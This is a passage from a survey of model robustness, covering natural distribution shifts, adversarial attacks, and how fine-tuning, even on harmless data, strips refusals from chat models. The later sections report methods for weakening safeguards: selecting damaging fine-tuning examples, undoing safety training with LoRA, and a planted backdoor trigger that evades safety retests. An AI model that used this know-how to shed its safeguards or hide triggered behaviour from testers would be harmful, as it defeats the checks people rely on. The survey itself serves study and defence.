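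Video frames were an exception. Adversarially trained models had an average $\rho$ of 6.7% and 4.9% on the two video datasets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ only slightly and the test uses the worst of them, much as an attack uses the worst small perturbation. But the average $\tau$ for ResNet-50 models was −8.5% and −0.7%. As in the invented example, adversarial training made the models more consistent but lowered their accuracy so much that the ordinary versions still did better on the worst frames.

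ImageNet-R was a partial exception, too. One adversarially trained network with an added denoising step had a $\rho$ of 22.7% and a $\tau$ of 5.7%, so it was more accurate on renditions than the model it came from. Liu and colleagues later tested 55 models and found the same pattern. The table gives the accuracy of two of their networks, ResNet-50 and the newer, larger ConvNeXt-L, under different training.

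| Network and training | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 75.9% | 17.9% | 0.1% | 35.4% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 66.1% | 9.1% | 2.6% | 40.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L, ordinary | 84.3% | 27.1% | 41.3% | 53.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarial | 78.1% | 17.7% | 14.1% | 59.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on a larger dataset | 86.6% | 30.6% | 59.8% | 64.2% |

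Adversarial training improved both networks' accuracy on renditions but reduced it on ObjectNet. Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape, which may explain the gain on renditions, since a cartoon of a dog keeps the dog's outline but loses the texture of its fur. Moayeri and colleagues found that it also makes networks rely more on backgrounds, which would be a handicap on ObjectNet because its objects appear in unusual settings.

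On ImageNet-A, adversarial training raised the accuracy of the ResNet-50 but sharply lowered that of the ConvNeXt-L. This is probably because the dataset excludes the photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 recognises, so almost any change to that network could only raise its score.

Liu and colleagues describe an "inherent tradeoff" between adversarial and natural robustness within a given architecture. That is too strong for their own results, since the tradeoff doesn't hold on ImageNet-R, which also measures natural robustness. The direction of the effect depends on the distribution shift.

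### What CLIP gained from broad data

A year after Taori and colleagues' study, CLIP achieved much larger gains on natural shifts. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that the model reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on naturally shifted images by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, its accuracy fell by about 6 points instead of 12.

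CLIP's robustness might have come from any of several differences between it and earlier classifiers. It learned from captions instead of class labels, used a different loss function, and had 400 million training images. Fang and colleagues separated these causes. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained one network on the captions and another on the class labels of the same images. The network trained on captions was no more robust. They also trained a network on a web collection without any language model, and it was about as accurate as CLIP trained on the same collection. Earlier studies had shown that random subsets of a dataset give the same effective robustness as the whole, so size alone couldn't be the cause either, which left the variety of the images as the remaining explanation. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise found that CLIP models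 were robust to these shifts when their data came from broad web collections but not when it came from captioned ImageNet images.

Varied training data might help by teaching a model to handle unfamiliar kinds of image, or just by making fewer kinds unfamiliar. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested these explanations in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, using LAION, a large web collection. They trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions such as sketches and paintings, and used it to select 57 million images that were almost all photographs. A CLIP model trained on these images scored 39.7% on photographs and 17.8% on renditions. Another, trained on a random sample of the same size in which about a tenth of the images were renditions, scored 37.0% on photographs and 39.6% on renditions.

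Much of CLIP's success on drawings therefore came from training on drawings. Photographs helped a little, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. But ImageNet-R hardly measures a distribution shift for a model trained on images from across the web, because those images already include renditions.

This also complicates effective robustness, which depends on the choice of standard test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compared ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when the test set was made from YFCC. A model tends to score lower on a standard test that doesn't match its training data, so the baseline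 predicts a low score on the shifted images too, which is easy to exceed. Part of CLIP's advantage in $\rho$ may come from this mismatch, although its smaller losses on many shifts are real.

Broad data helps much less against attacks. A varied collection brings $P_{train}$ closer to $P_{test}$ and so lowers the average error $R_{nat}$, but it doesn't train the model on the most damaging perturbation of each image, which determines $R_{adv}$. A few hundred million photographs contain plenty of fog and odd viewpoints, but practically none of the pixel patterns an attacker computes. *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley, 2023) showed that small perturbations could mislead CLIP and a similar model, DINOv2, even when the attacker didn't know which classes the user wanted to recognise.

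The weakness remains in newer systems. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images, use CLIP or a similar network to process the image. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found the original CLIP severely vulnerable to perturbations of at most 8/255 per pixel value. Robustness carried over to the full system best when the network had been adversarially pretrained at large scale on images and text together. Scale on images alone was less important. This agrees with the results for ΔCLIP, where robustness also required broad data and training that included the attacks.

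### Recent tests of vision-language models

Newer models are not uniformly robust to natural changes either. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about images with 133 kinds and degrees of alteration, none of them adversarial. On MMBench, which depends heavily on the image, severe darkening lowered scores by an average of 1.6 points. Mild glass blur, which looks much less serious to a person, lowered them by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and from bending the image. Turning the image upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at their highest severity.

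A model may lose little accuracy on altered images because the images contributed little in the first place. Saxena and colleagues also removed the images, and called the resulting loss of accuracy the visual gain. One model, Molmo2-8B, had a visual gain of 48.4 points on MMBench and lost 33.9 points to the worst alteration, or 70% of the gain. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test that relies more on reasoning, its visual gain was only 7.4 points and its worst loss was 5.6, or about three-quarters of the gain.

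Training against pixel attacks can make a model worse at other tests that are also called "adversarial". In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) compared 22 models, including adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP. These versions scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, such as a cat with a label reading "dog". Ordinary CLIP did better on both tests. A written label is far larger than the perturbations used in the fine-tuning. SigLIP2, a newer family trained on images and text, did best overall, which the study tentatively attributes to more diverse or better targeted training data.

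### Attacks on shifted images

Separate tests of natural and adversarial robustness leave out attacks on models that are already working on unfamiliar data, a case that matters in practice. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 adversarially robust models by attacking images from 23 shifted datasets. They also tried six attacks that were not used in training.

On ImageNet, accuracy under attack averaged 27 points lower on shifted images than on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, it was 18 or 20 points lower, depending on the type of attack. Some models did much worse than their ranking suggested. One method lost 46 points under attack when the images also had Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of nine.

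Li and colleagues found that, for most shifts, a model's accuracy under attack on ordinary images predicted its accuracy under attack on shifted images very well ($R^2$ above 0.9). The same was true of accuracy without an attack. But on CIFAR-10, neither kind of accuracy on ordinary images was clearly related to the other kind on shifted images.

The table shows this most clearly. It lists accuracies on CIFAR-10, and the shifted images include both corruptions and new datasets. CARD-Deck and PLAT were two of the leading methods in RobustBench's ranking for common corruptions, and the third row is a network with standard adversarial training.

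| Method | Ordinary images | Shifted images | Ordinary images under attack | Shifted images under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| PLAT | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |

A developer who picked the model with the best score on shifted images would have chosen one with no defence against attack. The third model was more robust to attack but scored almost 19 points lower on shifted images.

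Even when results on one test predict results on the other, a large gain on the first may come with only a small gain on the second. For fog on ImageNet, models with ten more points of accuracy under attack on clear images had only about one more point on foggy ones. Li and colleagues extend the overall trend to estimate that a model with perfect robustness on ordinary ImageNet images would still score only 43% under attack on shifted ones. No model is close to perfect robustness, so the trend may not hold that far.

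### Small changes to biological data

Biological foundation models learn from protein structures, which are measured in experiments and can have errors and missing parts. *(Be Cautious!) Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust to Biologically Plausible Perturbations*, presented at ICML in 2026, ran 2,128 experiments on 11 such models. It tested realistic faults in the data, such as noise in the positions of atoms, and ordinary processing choices, such as how close two parts of a protein must be for the model to treat them as neighbours. Most of the models were vulnerable to both.

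The processing choices could greatly reduce the models' performance without any attacker. GearNet predicts a protein's function from a graph that links neighbouring parts. *Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust*, Duan and Zhang's talk on the study, reports that GearNet's score fell from 0.7 to 0.1 in the worst case when the graph changed by only 1%. The models also had different weaknesses. Renaming the building blocks in a protein file badly affected ESM-3, which relies on the sequence, but not ProNet, which relies on the structure.

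Realistic faults lowered GearNet's accuracy by 6% to 15% but hardly affected BLAST, an older tool that compares protein sequences. Duan and Zhang conclude that foundation models are more brittle than classical tools. The comparison favors BLAST, though, because noise in atomic positions doesn't alter the sequence that BLAST uses.

CryoDRGN, which reconstructs a three-dimensional structure from many electron-microscope images, was surprisingly robust to attack. Its resolution stayed at 3.5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) at every attack strength tested. Duan and Zhang suggest that errors average out over the many images. But the resolution worsened to 8.6 ångströms under the most severe blur and to 64.7 under the largest displacement of the images. Testing only the attack would have missed these failures, which can occur without an attacker.

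### What a high score supports

A high score on a new dataset estimates average accuracy on data from the same source. To treat it as evidence about other shifts, a developer has to know what the model was trained on. If the model has already learned from thousands of sketches, recognising more of them is little evidence that it can handle other shifts. The degree of the shift also matters. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that one model's advantage over another can disappear when a shift becomes only slightly stronger, even among large pretrained models.

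A model's accuracy under attack is an upper limit on its accuracy against the worst changes the attack is allowed to make. If a model keeps 60% accuracy, it got the other 40% of the images wrong, either from the start or after the attack altered them. The attack found no error close to the remaining 60%, but a better search might.

The limit also applies only to the changes the attacker was allowed to make. Studies disagree over whether transformers withstand attacks better than older networks, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the studies' different perturbation budgets. They recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets. Changing the type of attack can matter even more. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including colour changes and spatial distortions, each at 20 strengths. Against the worst of these attacks,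 every model did worse than random guessing.

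## How fine-tuning weakens robustness and safeguards

A test result describes one fixed set of weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a model can lose robustness that it had when its developer tested it. Starting from the released weights $\theta_0$, fine-tuning looks for the change $\Delta\theta$ that gives the lowest loss on a smaller dataset $D$, such as a company's customer-service records:

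$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D}L(f_{\theta_0+\Delta\theta}(x),y)$$

The fine-tuning loss is computed only on the examples in $D$. If $D$ contains no attacked images and no harmful requests, the loss does not penalize the model for getting worse at handling them.

The provider of a foundation model usually trains and tests it before release, and customers later fine-tune it as part of their own development. The provider's test results therefore apply to the original model, not the fine-tuned one. Customers can fine-tune a model without having its weights. A Stanford HAI policy brief (2024) points out that companies with closed models let customers upload data for fine-tuning, which brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

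Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while linear probing trains only the final classification layer. Methods such as LoRA fall between these extremes and use fewer resources than full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds a correction made by multiplying two thin matrices, giving $W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $r$ is the shorter dimension of $B$ and $A$, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a correction with $r=8$ has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million.

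### Robustness to pixel attacks rises, then falls

The most detailed study of image classifiers is *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, by Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (ICCV 2025). They took a network pretrained on 14 million images and fine-tuned it with seven methods on six datasets, producing 231 models. They used five of the datasets to measure robustness to attack and the sixth to measure robustness to natural shifts. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, and they repeated it every 50 steps early in training.

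On Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes, ordinary accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps with most methods. Accuracy under attack climbed to about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. Part of the rise occurred because the new classification layer starts with random weights, so the model initially gets nearly every ordinary image wrong and can't do better under attack.

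Li and colleagues attribute the fall in robustness to the weak, easily reversed features that Tsipras and colleagues described. Fine-tuning first uses the pretrained features, then gains its last points of accuracy from weak features in the new data. Robustness fell gently on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes all occur in the pretraining data, and much more steeply on Caltech256 and on datasets of bird species and dog breeds, where the classes differ in fine detail.

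Li and colleagues also extend Tsipras and colleagues' calculation. To be right 99% of the time, a classifier that averages $m$ weak features needs each feature's mean to be at least $2.33/\sqrt{m}$ on the correct side of zero, so a model that uses more features can rely on weaker ones. Li and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning makes a model more vulnerable, but they count a feature as new even when fine-tuning has only raised its weight. Larger weights don't necessarily make a model more vulnerable, since doubling every weight in a linear classifier changes none of its answers. The evidence for their conclusion therefore has to come from the experiments.

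The researchers compared methods by plotting ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack throughout training, keeping the best combinations and measuring the area under the resulting curve. Full fine-tuning and linear probing scored below average on all five datasets. BitFit, which adjusts only the constant terms in each layer, scored highest on the two CIFAR datasets. Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules, scored highest on the other three, but by only 0.01 over BitFit on each.

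Li and colleagues tested natural shifts with the sixth dataset, DomainNet, which shows the same kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, clip art and quick drawings. They fine-tuned on one style and tested on the others. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose along with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off below it, with only a slight decline late in training that they attribute to overfitting. Full fine-tuning, which resisted attacks poorly, had the highest average peak accuracy on unfamiliar styles, 73%, and linear probing had the lowest, 61%. Stopping fine-tuning early may preserve some robustness to attack, but it reduces accuracy and gains little against natural shifts.

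The original network had no adversarial training, so the study doesn't show how quickly fine-tuning would remove a defence that a provider built in.

Adversarial fine-tuning of the whole model can restore robustness, but Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, found it up to ten times slower than ordinary training. They instead trained a small network that cleans each image before the foundation model receives it, and left nearly all of the foundation model unchanged. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 1.2% to 40.3% but lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 91.6% to 79.3%. They also report 66.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, but AutoAttack is supposed to be the stronger test and should give a lower figure, so 40.3% is the better guide to robustness.

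### Harmless data and lost refusals

Providers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that customers can weaken these refusals without meaning to. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They gave the fine-tuned models 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share rated 5.

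For comparison, they fine-tuned both models on 100 openly harmful examples and on ten examples that contained nothing toxic but were written to weaken refusals.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Ten subtly harmful examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
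| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the models trained on Alpaca and Dolly for one epoch and on the small harmful sets for five or ten. Even so, data designed to weaken safeguards did far more damage with far fewer examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost under $0.20 and raised its harmfulness rate to 88.8%.

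Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those the harmless data weakened most. Larger weight updates generally increased the damage, but more passes through the data did not always. Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The new training may overwrite what the safety training taught, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or training a model to be more helpful may work directly against its training to refuse.

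### Which harmless examples do the damage

Later researchers asked whether a few examples cause most of the damage to safeguards. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Luxi He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. They reported that this raised the share of harmful requests the model went along with to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Many of the damaging examples were lists, bullet points or maths questions.

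Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights during training. They made an unsafe copy of each model and called the difference $V$ between its weights and the original's the danger direction. The projection

$$p(t)=\frac{\langle\theta_t-\theta_0,\,V\rangle}{\|V\|}$$

measures how far the weights $\theta_t$ have moved in that direction after $t$ steps. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, on 5,000 examples from Dolly, $p$ rose from 0 to about 6 while the model's safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, but the safety score dropped below 1. A model can apparently tolerate some movement before it loses its refusals quickly, so a good test result halfway through training may be falsely reassuring. The weights also moved in the danger direction in two other models and with Alpaca, although the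 loss of safety was sometimes more even.

They then gave each harmless example a risk score, based on whether its gradient would push the weights more towards the unsafe copy or a safer one. To check the scores, they trained separate models on five groups of 1,000 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B and Dolly, attack success was 79.8% after training on the riskiest group, and 57.3%, 37.5%, 5.3% and 4.7% for the other groups, in order of decreasing risk. Attack success after training on the safest group was below 5% for every model and dataset they tried. The gradient method of He and colleagues was much less reliable in this comparison. For Qwen3-8B and Dolly, attack success was 3.5% after training on the group it ranked riskiest and 15.6% after training on the group it ranked safest.

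*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging than the results above about whether a developer could keep a model safe by dropping the risky examples. In its experiments, full fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 6.2% to about 75%. Fine-tuning on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety training still raised it to 53% or 67%, depending on the method used to rank the examples.

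However, the training also reduced the models' general ability. The same 100 examples lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With 5,000 examples the score fell to 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and any developer would notice that drop. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are better evidence that fine-tuning weakened refusals in particular, since 100 examples raised attack success from 7.3% to 63.6% but lowered the MMLU score only from 74.3% to 69.7%.

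The fine-tuning method may explain much of the disagreement. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100 Alpaca examples using LoRA, attacks on the resulting model succeeded 2.4% of the time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also used LoRA for their main tests. How much the training changes the weights seems to matter at least as much as which examples it uses.

### Why refusals are easy to lose and restore

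Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognise harmful requests but disturbs the last layers, which turn that recognition into a refusal. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal signal still grows from layer to layer, but a compliance signal grows earlier and ends up stronger.

They tested this by copying internal activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one at the first word of the answer. Copying the final layer's activity restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. But that activity almost entirely determines the first word, so the figure would be close to 100% whatever had weakened the refusals. Simpler interventions give better evidence. Starting each answer with "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one fine-tuned version of Llama, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples,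 further training on ten examples of refusals cut the rate to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 refusals were enough. So few examples are very unlikely to have taught the model from scratch what is harmful.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Safety Offset Learning* that an example's effect on safeguards depends on the change in behaviour it requires. An openly harmful example trains a model to answer a request it would have refused. A harmless example can do the same if the model at first wrongly refuses the request, perhaps because the wording sounds dangerous. They compared fine-tuning on such harmless examples with fine-tuning on ordinary and openly harmful data in three models. The table gives the average harmfulness of the models' answers to harmful requests, from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help).

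| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests (Alpaca) | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Harmless requests that the model often refuses | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Openly harmful requests | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

A standard content filter flagged every openly harmful example and none of the harmless ones that the models tended to refuse.

Training a model on harmless requests that it initially refuses doesn't always weaken its safeguards. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B at first refused 94% of the requests in one harmless dataset and 91% in another. It stopped refusing 5% of harmful requests after training on the first dataset and 69% after training on the second. The first dataset had a superficial cue that let the model learn a narrow exception, while the second had no such cue, so the model became less inclined to refuse in general.

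Mixing in ordinary data helped only partly. Wang, Hu and colleagues varied the share of often-refused requests in a set of 1,000 examples. As the share rose from 10% to 100%, the proportion of harmful requests that the model did not refuse rose from 11% to 94%, with most of the increase above a 70% share. Adding up to 2,000 ordinary examples to the full set made the answers less harmful on average, but in all but one mixture the model still did not refuse at least 79% of harmful requests. Even without the added data, the average harmfulness was only 2.47, so the answers were often not seriously harmful even when the model did not refuse.

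A company might accidentally cause this kind of damage by training an assistant to stop refusing innocent questions, such as those asked in a pharmacy about lethal drug doses. But the study used data made for the experiment, and no one has tested whether real company data have the same effect. The theory also doesn't explain the damage that Guo and colleagues measured after fine-tuning on Alpaca, because a model seldom refuses ordinary requests even before fine-tuning. Larger changes to the weights are a more likely cause there.

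### The "unintentional adversary"

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, a benchmark for image generators, use the term "unintentional adversary" for a well-meaning user or provider who weakens a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data. They tested eleven methods that stop Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, from producing content such as nudity or violence. After fine-tuning each protected model on everyday photographs, they measured the change $\Delta_h$ in its harmfulness on a set of harmful prompts and converted it into a robustness score:

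$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta_h}}$$

An $R$ of 0.5 means no change. Four of the eleven methods scored below 0.5 after full fine-tuning on general images, with the lowest at 0.149. Six scored below 0.5 after fine-tuning on data with non-English prompts. Fine-tuning on general images also improved image quality for all eleven methods, so a developer who checked only image quality would have found nothing wrong.

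The robustness score makes small changes look large. The benchmark's safety formula measures harmfulness from 0 to 100, and a robustness score of 0.149 corresponds to a rise of only 1.7 points on that scale. Seven methods scored above 0.5 on general images, which means harmful output became rarer. The results support retesting after fine-tuning, but they don't show that safeguards generally collapse.

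### Accident, attack or neither

When benign fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, the failure is natural by the criteria of intent, search and form, although the term "unintentional adversary" suggests that it is neither natural nor adversarial. A company that fine-tunes a model on Alpaca doesn't want it to lose its refusals, nobody picked the examples because they cause that loss, and the examples are ordinary text. The failure can also count as a distribution shift, since the fine-tuning data contain practically no harmful requests but the model later receives some.

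The case looks unusual because the safeguard existed to stop people with bad intentions, but the company weakens it by accident during fine-tuning. Someone else may then exploit the weakness in deployment with a plain request and no jailbreak, so the failure has both an accidental and a hostile cause. The failure can also happen without a hostile user, as in Qi and colleagues' example of a tutoring chatbot for high-school students that starts to produce harmful content well outside its educational purpose.

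Other harmless data meet some of the criteria. He and colleagues searched for damaging examples, but the ones they found were ordinary, like the photographs in ImageNet-A. The often-refused requests in *Safety Offset Learning* came from a search and were also artificial in form. In both cases the researchers wanted to understand the failure, but a customer could upload the same examples to remove a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues warned of this in 2023, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their risk scores could help an attacker choose data. As with web pages of unknown origin, no one could tell the motive from the data alone.

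### Defences against accident and attack

Filtering the content of uploaded data is a poor defence against accidental damage, which comes from data with no harmful content, and against attackers, who can write examples that look harmless. When Qi and colleagues ran their 100 openly harmful examples through OpenAI's moderation tool, it flagged only 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4 flagged all 100, but neither tool flagged any of their ten subtle examples. Filtering also requires the provider to inspect customers' data, which may be confidential.

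Gradients can help identify training examples that weaken safeguards, including ones few developers would suspect from their content. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, an open fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers, and removed the top 20%. Across three families of models, training on the remaining examples cut the success of GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to a harmful request, by up to 22% compared with training on the full dataset. The models' other abilities mostly stayed the same or improved. The scoring took about an hour on eight high-end processors. The removed examples included arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to use software tools.

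This filter deals with accidental damage and so makes the model harder to attack later, but it is less certain to stop someone who designs the fine-tuning data. Reddy and colleagues also tested whether gradients can pick out insecure code, since fine-tuning on such code can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas. An insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

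Limiting how far the weights can move, as LoRA does, takes little compute and protects well against accidental damage from small datasets. In Guo and colleagues' test with 100 Alpaca examples, the standard Llama-3.1-8B kept its refusals and nearly all of its general knowledge under LoRA. But with 5,000 examples, attack success under LoRA rose to 44.8%. *HyperSafe* (2026) likewise cites earlier work in which harmless fine-tuning with LoRA raised the rate of harmful answers from under 5% to over 40%. ASAM, a method that steers training towards weights where small changes have less effect, gave weaker protection than LoRA in most of Guo and colleagues' tests. Both methods work the same way whatever the training data contain, so neither is a real obstacle to an attacker. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues used LoRA itself to undo the safety training of a much larger Llama model.

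A provider can also mix safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, into every customer's data. Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. With the Alpaca dataset, 500 safety examples lowered the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 lowered it no further. The effect was larger for deliberate attacks. A hundred safety examples cut the rate for the 100 openly harmful examples from 91.8% to 23.0%, and ten cut the rate for the ten subtle examples from 87.3% to 13.0%. Every result was still well above the original model's rate. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could respond with more or different data.

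Adding refusals after fine-tuning worked better when safeguards had been weakened by accident, as the recovery with ten examples showed. It usually reduced performance only slightly, but one fully fine-tuned Llama model lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

Retesting is the most dependable way to discover accidental damage. The rise in harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca is about ten times the sampling error of a test with 330 requests. The test has to cover safety as well as the customer's own task, and the developer has to repeat it after every round of fine-tuning. An attacker can evade the test with a backdoor. Qi and colleagues planted one in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the model's harmfulness rate on their usual test was 4.2%, close to the original model's 1.8%, but it was 63.3% when they added the trigger to the same requests.

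*HyperSafe* leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attaches a separate network that scores each incoming prompt for safety. This avoids the risk that repairing the weights will damage what the customer trained the model to do, and it doesn't require control over the fine-tuning. A provider that hosts the model can keep the check in place even if the customer doesn't want it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can remove the check, leave out the safety examples and skip the retest, so for open models these defences protect only developers who want to keep the safeguards.

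## Ordinary and hostile prompts

A chat model that still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning also has to handle whatever else people type. Some users misspell words, some ask about subjects that are rare in the training data, and a few want answers that the model should refuse to give. The table applies the criteria of intent, search and form to the common cases.

| What the user types | Intent | Search | Artificial form |
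|---|---|---|---|
| A typo or a paraphrase | No | No | No |
| Invisible characters that came along with pasted text | No | No | Yes |
| A question on an unfamiliar subject | No | No | No |
| A typo or an easy question that researchers chose because models fail on it | No | Yes | No |
| A forbidden request in plain words | Yes | No | No |
| A jailbreak that hides the request in a story | Yes | Usually | No |
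| A jailbreak that adds a computed string of characters | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A plainly worded request for forbidden content is the text version of Gilmer and colleagues' test set attack, since the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model makes an error. A prompt's form is a poor guide to the sender's intent. A story that hides a harmful request reads like fiction, and a prompt full of invisible characters may come from someone who copied text from a web page.

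Typos appear in two rows because a typo can be accidental or found by an attacker's search. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu et al., 2023), an early test of the model, measured adversarial robustness with AdvGLUE, a set of short language tasks with typos, distracting sentences and other changes meant to mislead models. The changes to film reviews misled ChatGPT 39.9% of the time, less often than any of the nine other models. To test ChatGPT on unfamiliar data, the paper used datasets from 2022, because ChatGPT's training text ran to 2021 and might have included anything older. On one of these datasets, a set of product reviews, ChatGPT scored 60.6 out of 100, the same as a model with only 435 million parameters.

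### Typos and formatting

Random changes to a prompt can do damage even when no one searches for harmful ones. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on classification tasks. Some changes affected only the prompt's layout, while others altered the text with keyboard typos, markup, and invisible or look-alike characters. For each task, they altered each of 200 examples in 200 random ways.

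Layout changes cut accuracy by 26% for Llama, 18% for Qwen and 17% for Olmo, relative to the unaltered prompts. Text changes cut it by 21%, 3% and 27%, respectively. These averages overstate how much such changes lower accuracy in general, because the study kept only tasks on which the changes had lowered it by more than 1%.

One might expect random changes to push a model's internal scores up as often as down, so that the effects cancel. They often don't, because networks are nonlinear. Imagine a component that squares its input. An input of 0 gives 0. If noise moves the input to +1 or −1 equally often, the noise averages zero but the output is always 1. Zhou and colleagues call this average displacement perturbation-induced bias:

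$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[M_i(x+\delta)-M_i(x)\big]$$

Here $M_i$ is one of the model's outputs, such as the score for the answer "yes", and $\delta$ is the random change to the prompt's numerical representation $x$. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\phi$, the change moves this output by less than

$$\epsilon_i=C_i+c\,\gamma_i\sqrt{2n\ln(2m/\phi)}$$

for all $m$ prompts in a set. $C_i$ is the largest bias on any of the prompts. The second term covers the random spread around the average. It grows with the number of input values $n$, the largest change $c$ to any one of them, and $\gamma_i$, the output's maximum sensitivity to its input.

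Their repair reduces the first term by estimating the bias from the prompt's internal representation and subtracting it from the output. This requires access to the weights but no correct answers. For layout changes, the repair recovered 93% of the lost accuracy for Qwen, 68% for Olmo and 20% for Llama. For text changes, it recovered between 51% and 66%. The repair also lowered accuracy on unaltered prompts, by 3% to 5% in the layout experiments and by up to 16% in the text experiments.

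Losses this large seem to conflict with Sutton and colleagues' finding that random noise rarely causes errors in image classifiers. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of dimensions. In each of their tasks, the models' internal features varied mainly along four or five directions, so a random change to them is much more likely to point towards the decision boundary than a random change to an image's thousands of pixel values.

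Text changes also reduce accuracy on tasks other than classification. In a preliminary test with Qwen, they lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 34 percentage points on school maths problems and 36 points on trivia questions. Correcting an early layer recovered most of the loss, but correcting layer 32 made the results worse.

### New users and new habits

The overall mix of prompts can also change as new people arrive and existing users find new uses. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies this change using WildChat, a collection of a million real queries that people sent to OpenAI models in exchange for free access. Its framework, LENS, sorts the English prompts by date, place and type of user (how early people joined and how much they wrote), which gives 192 pairs of training data and shifted test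 data.

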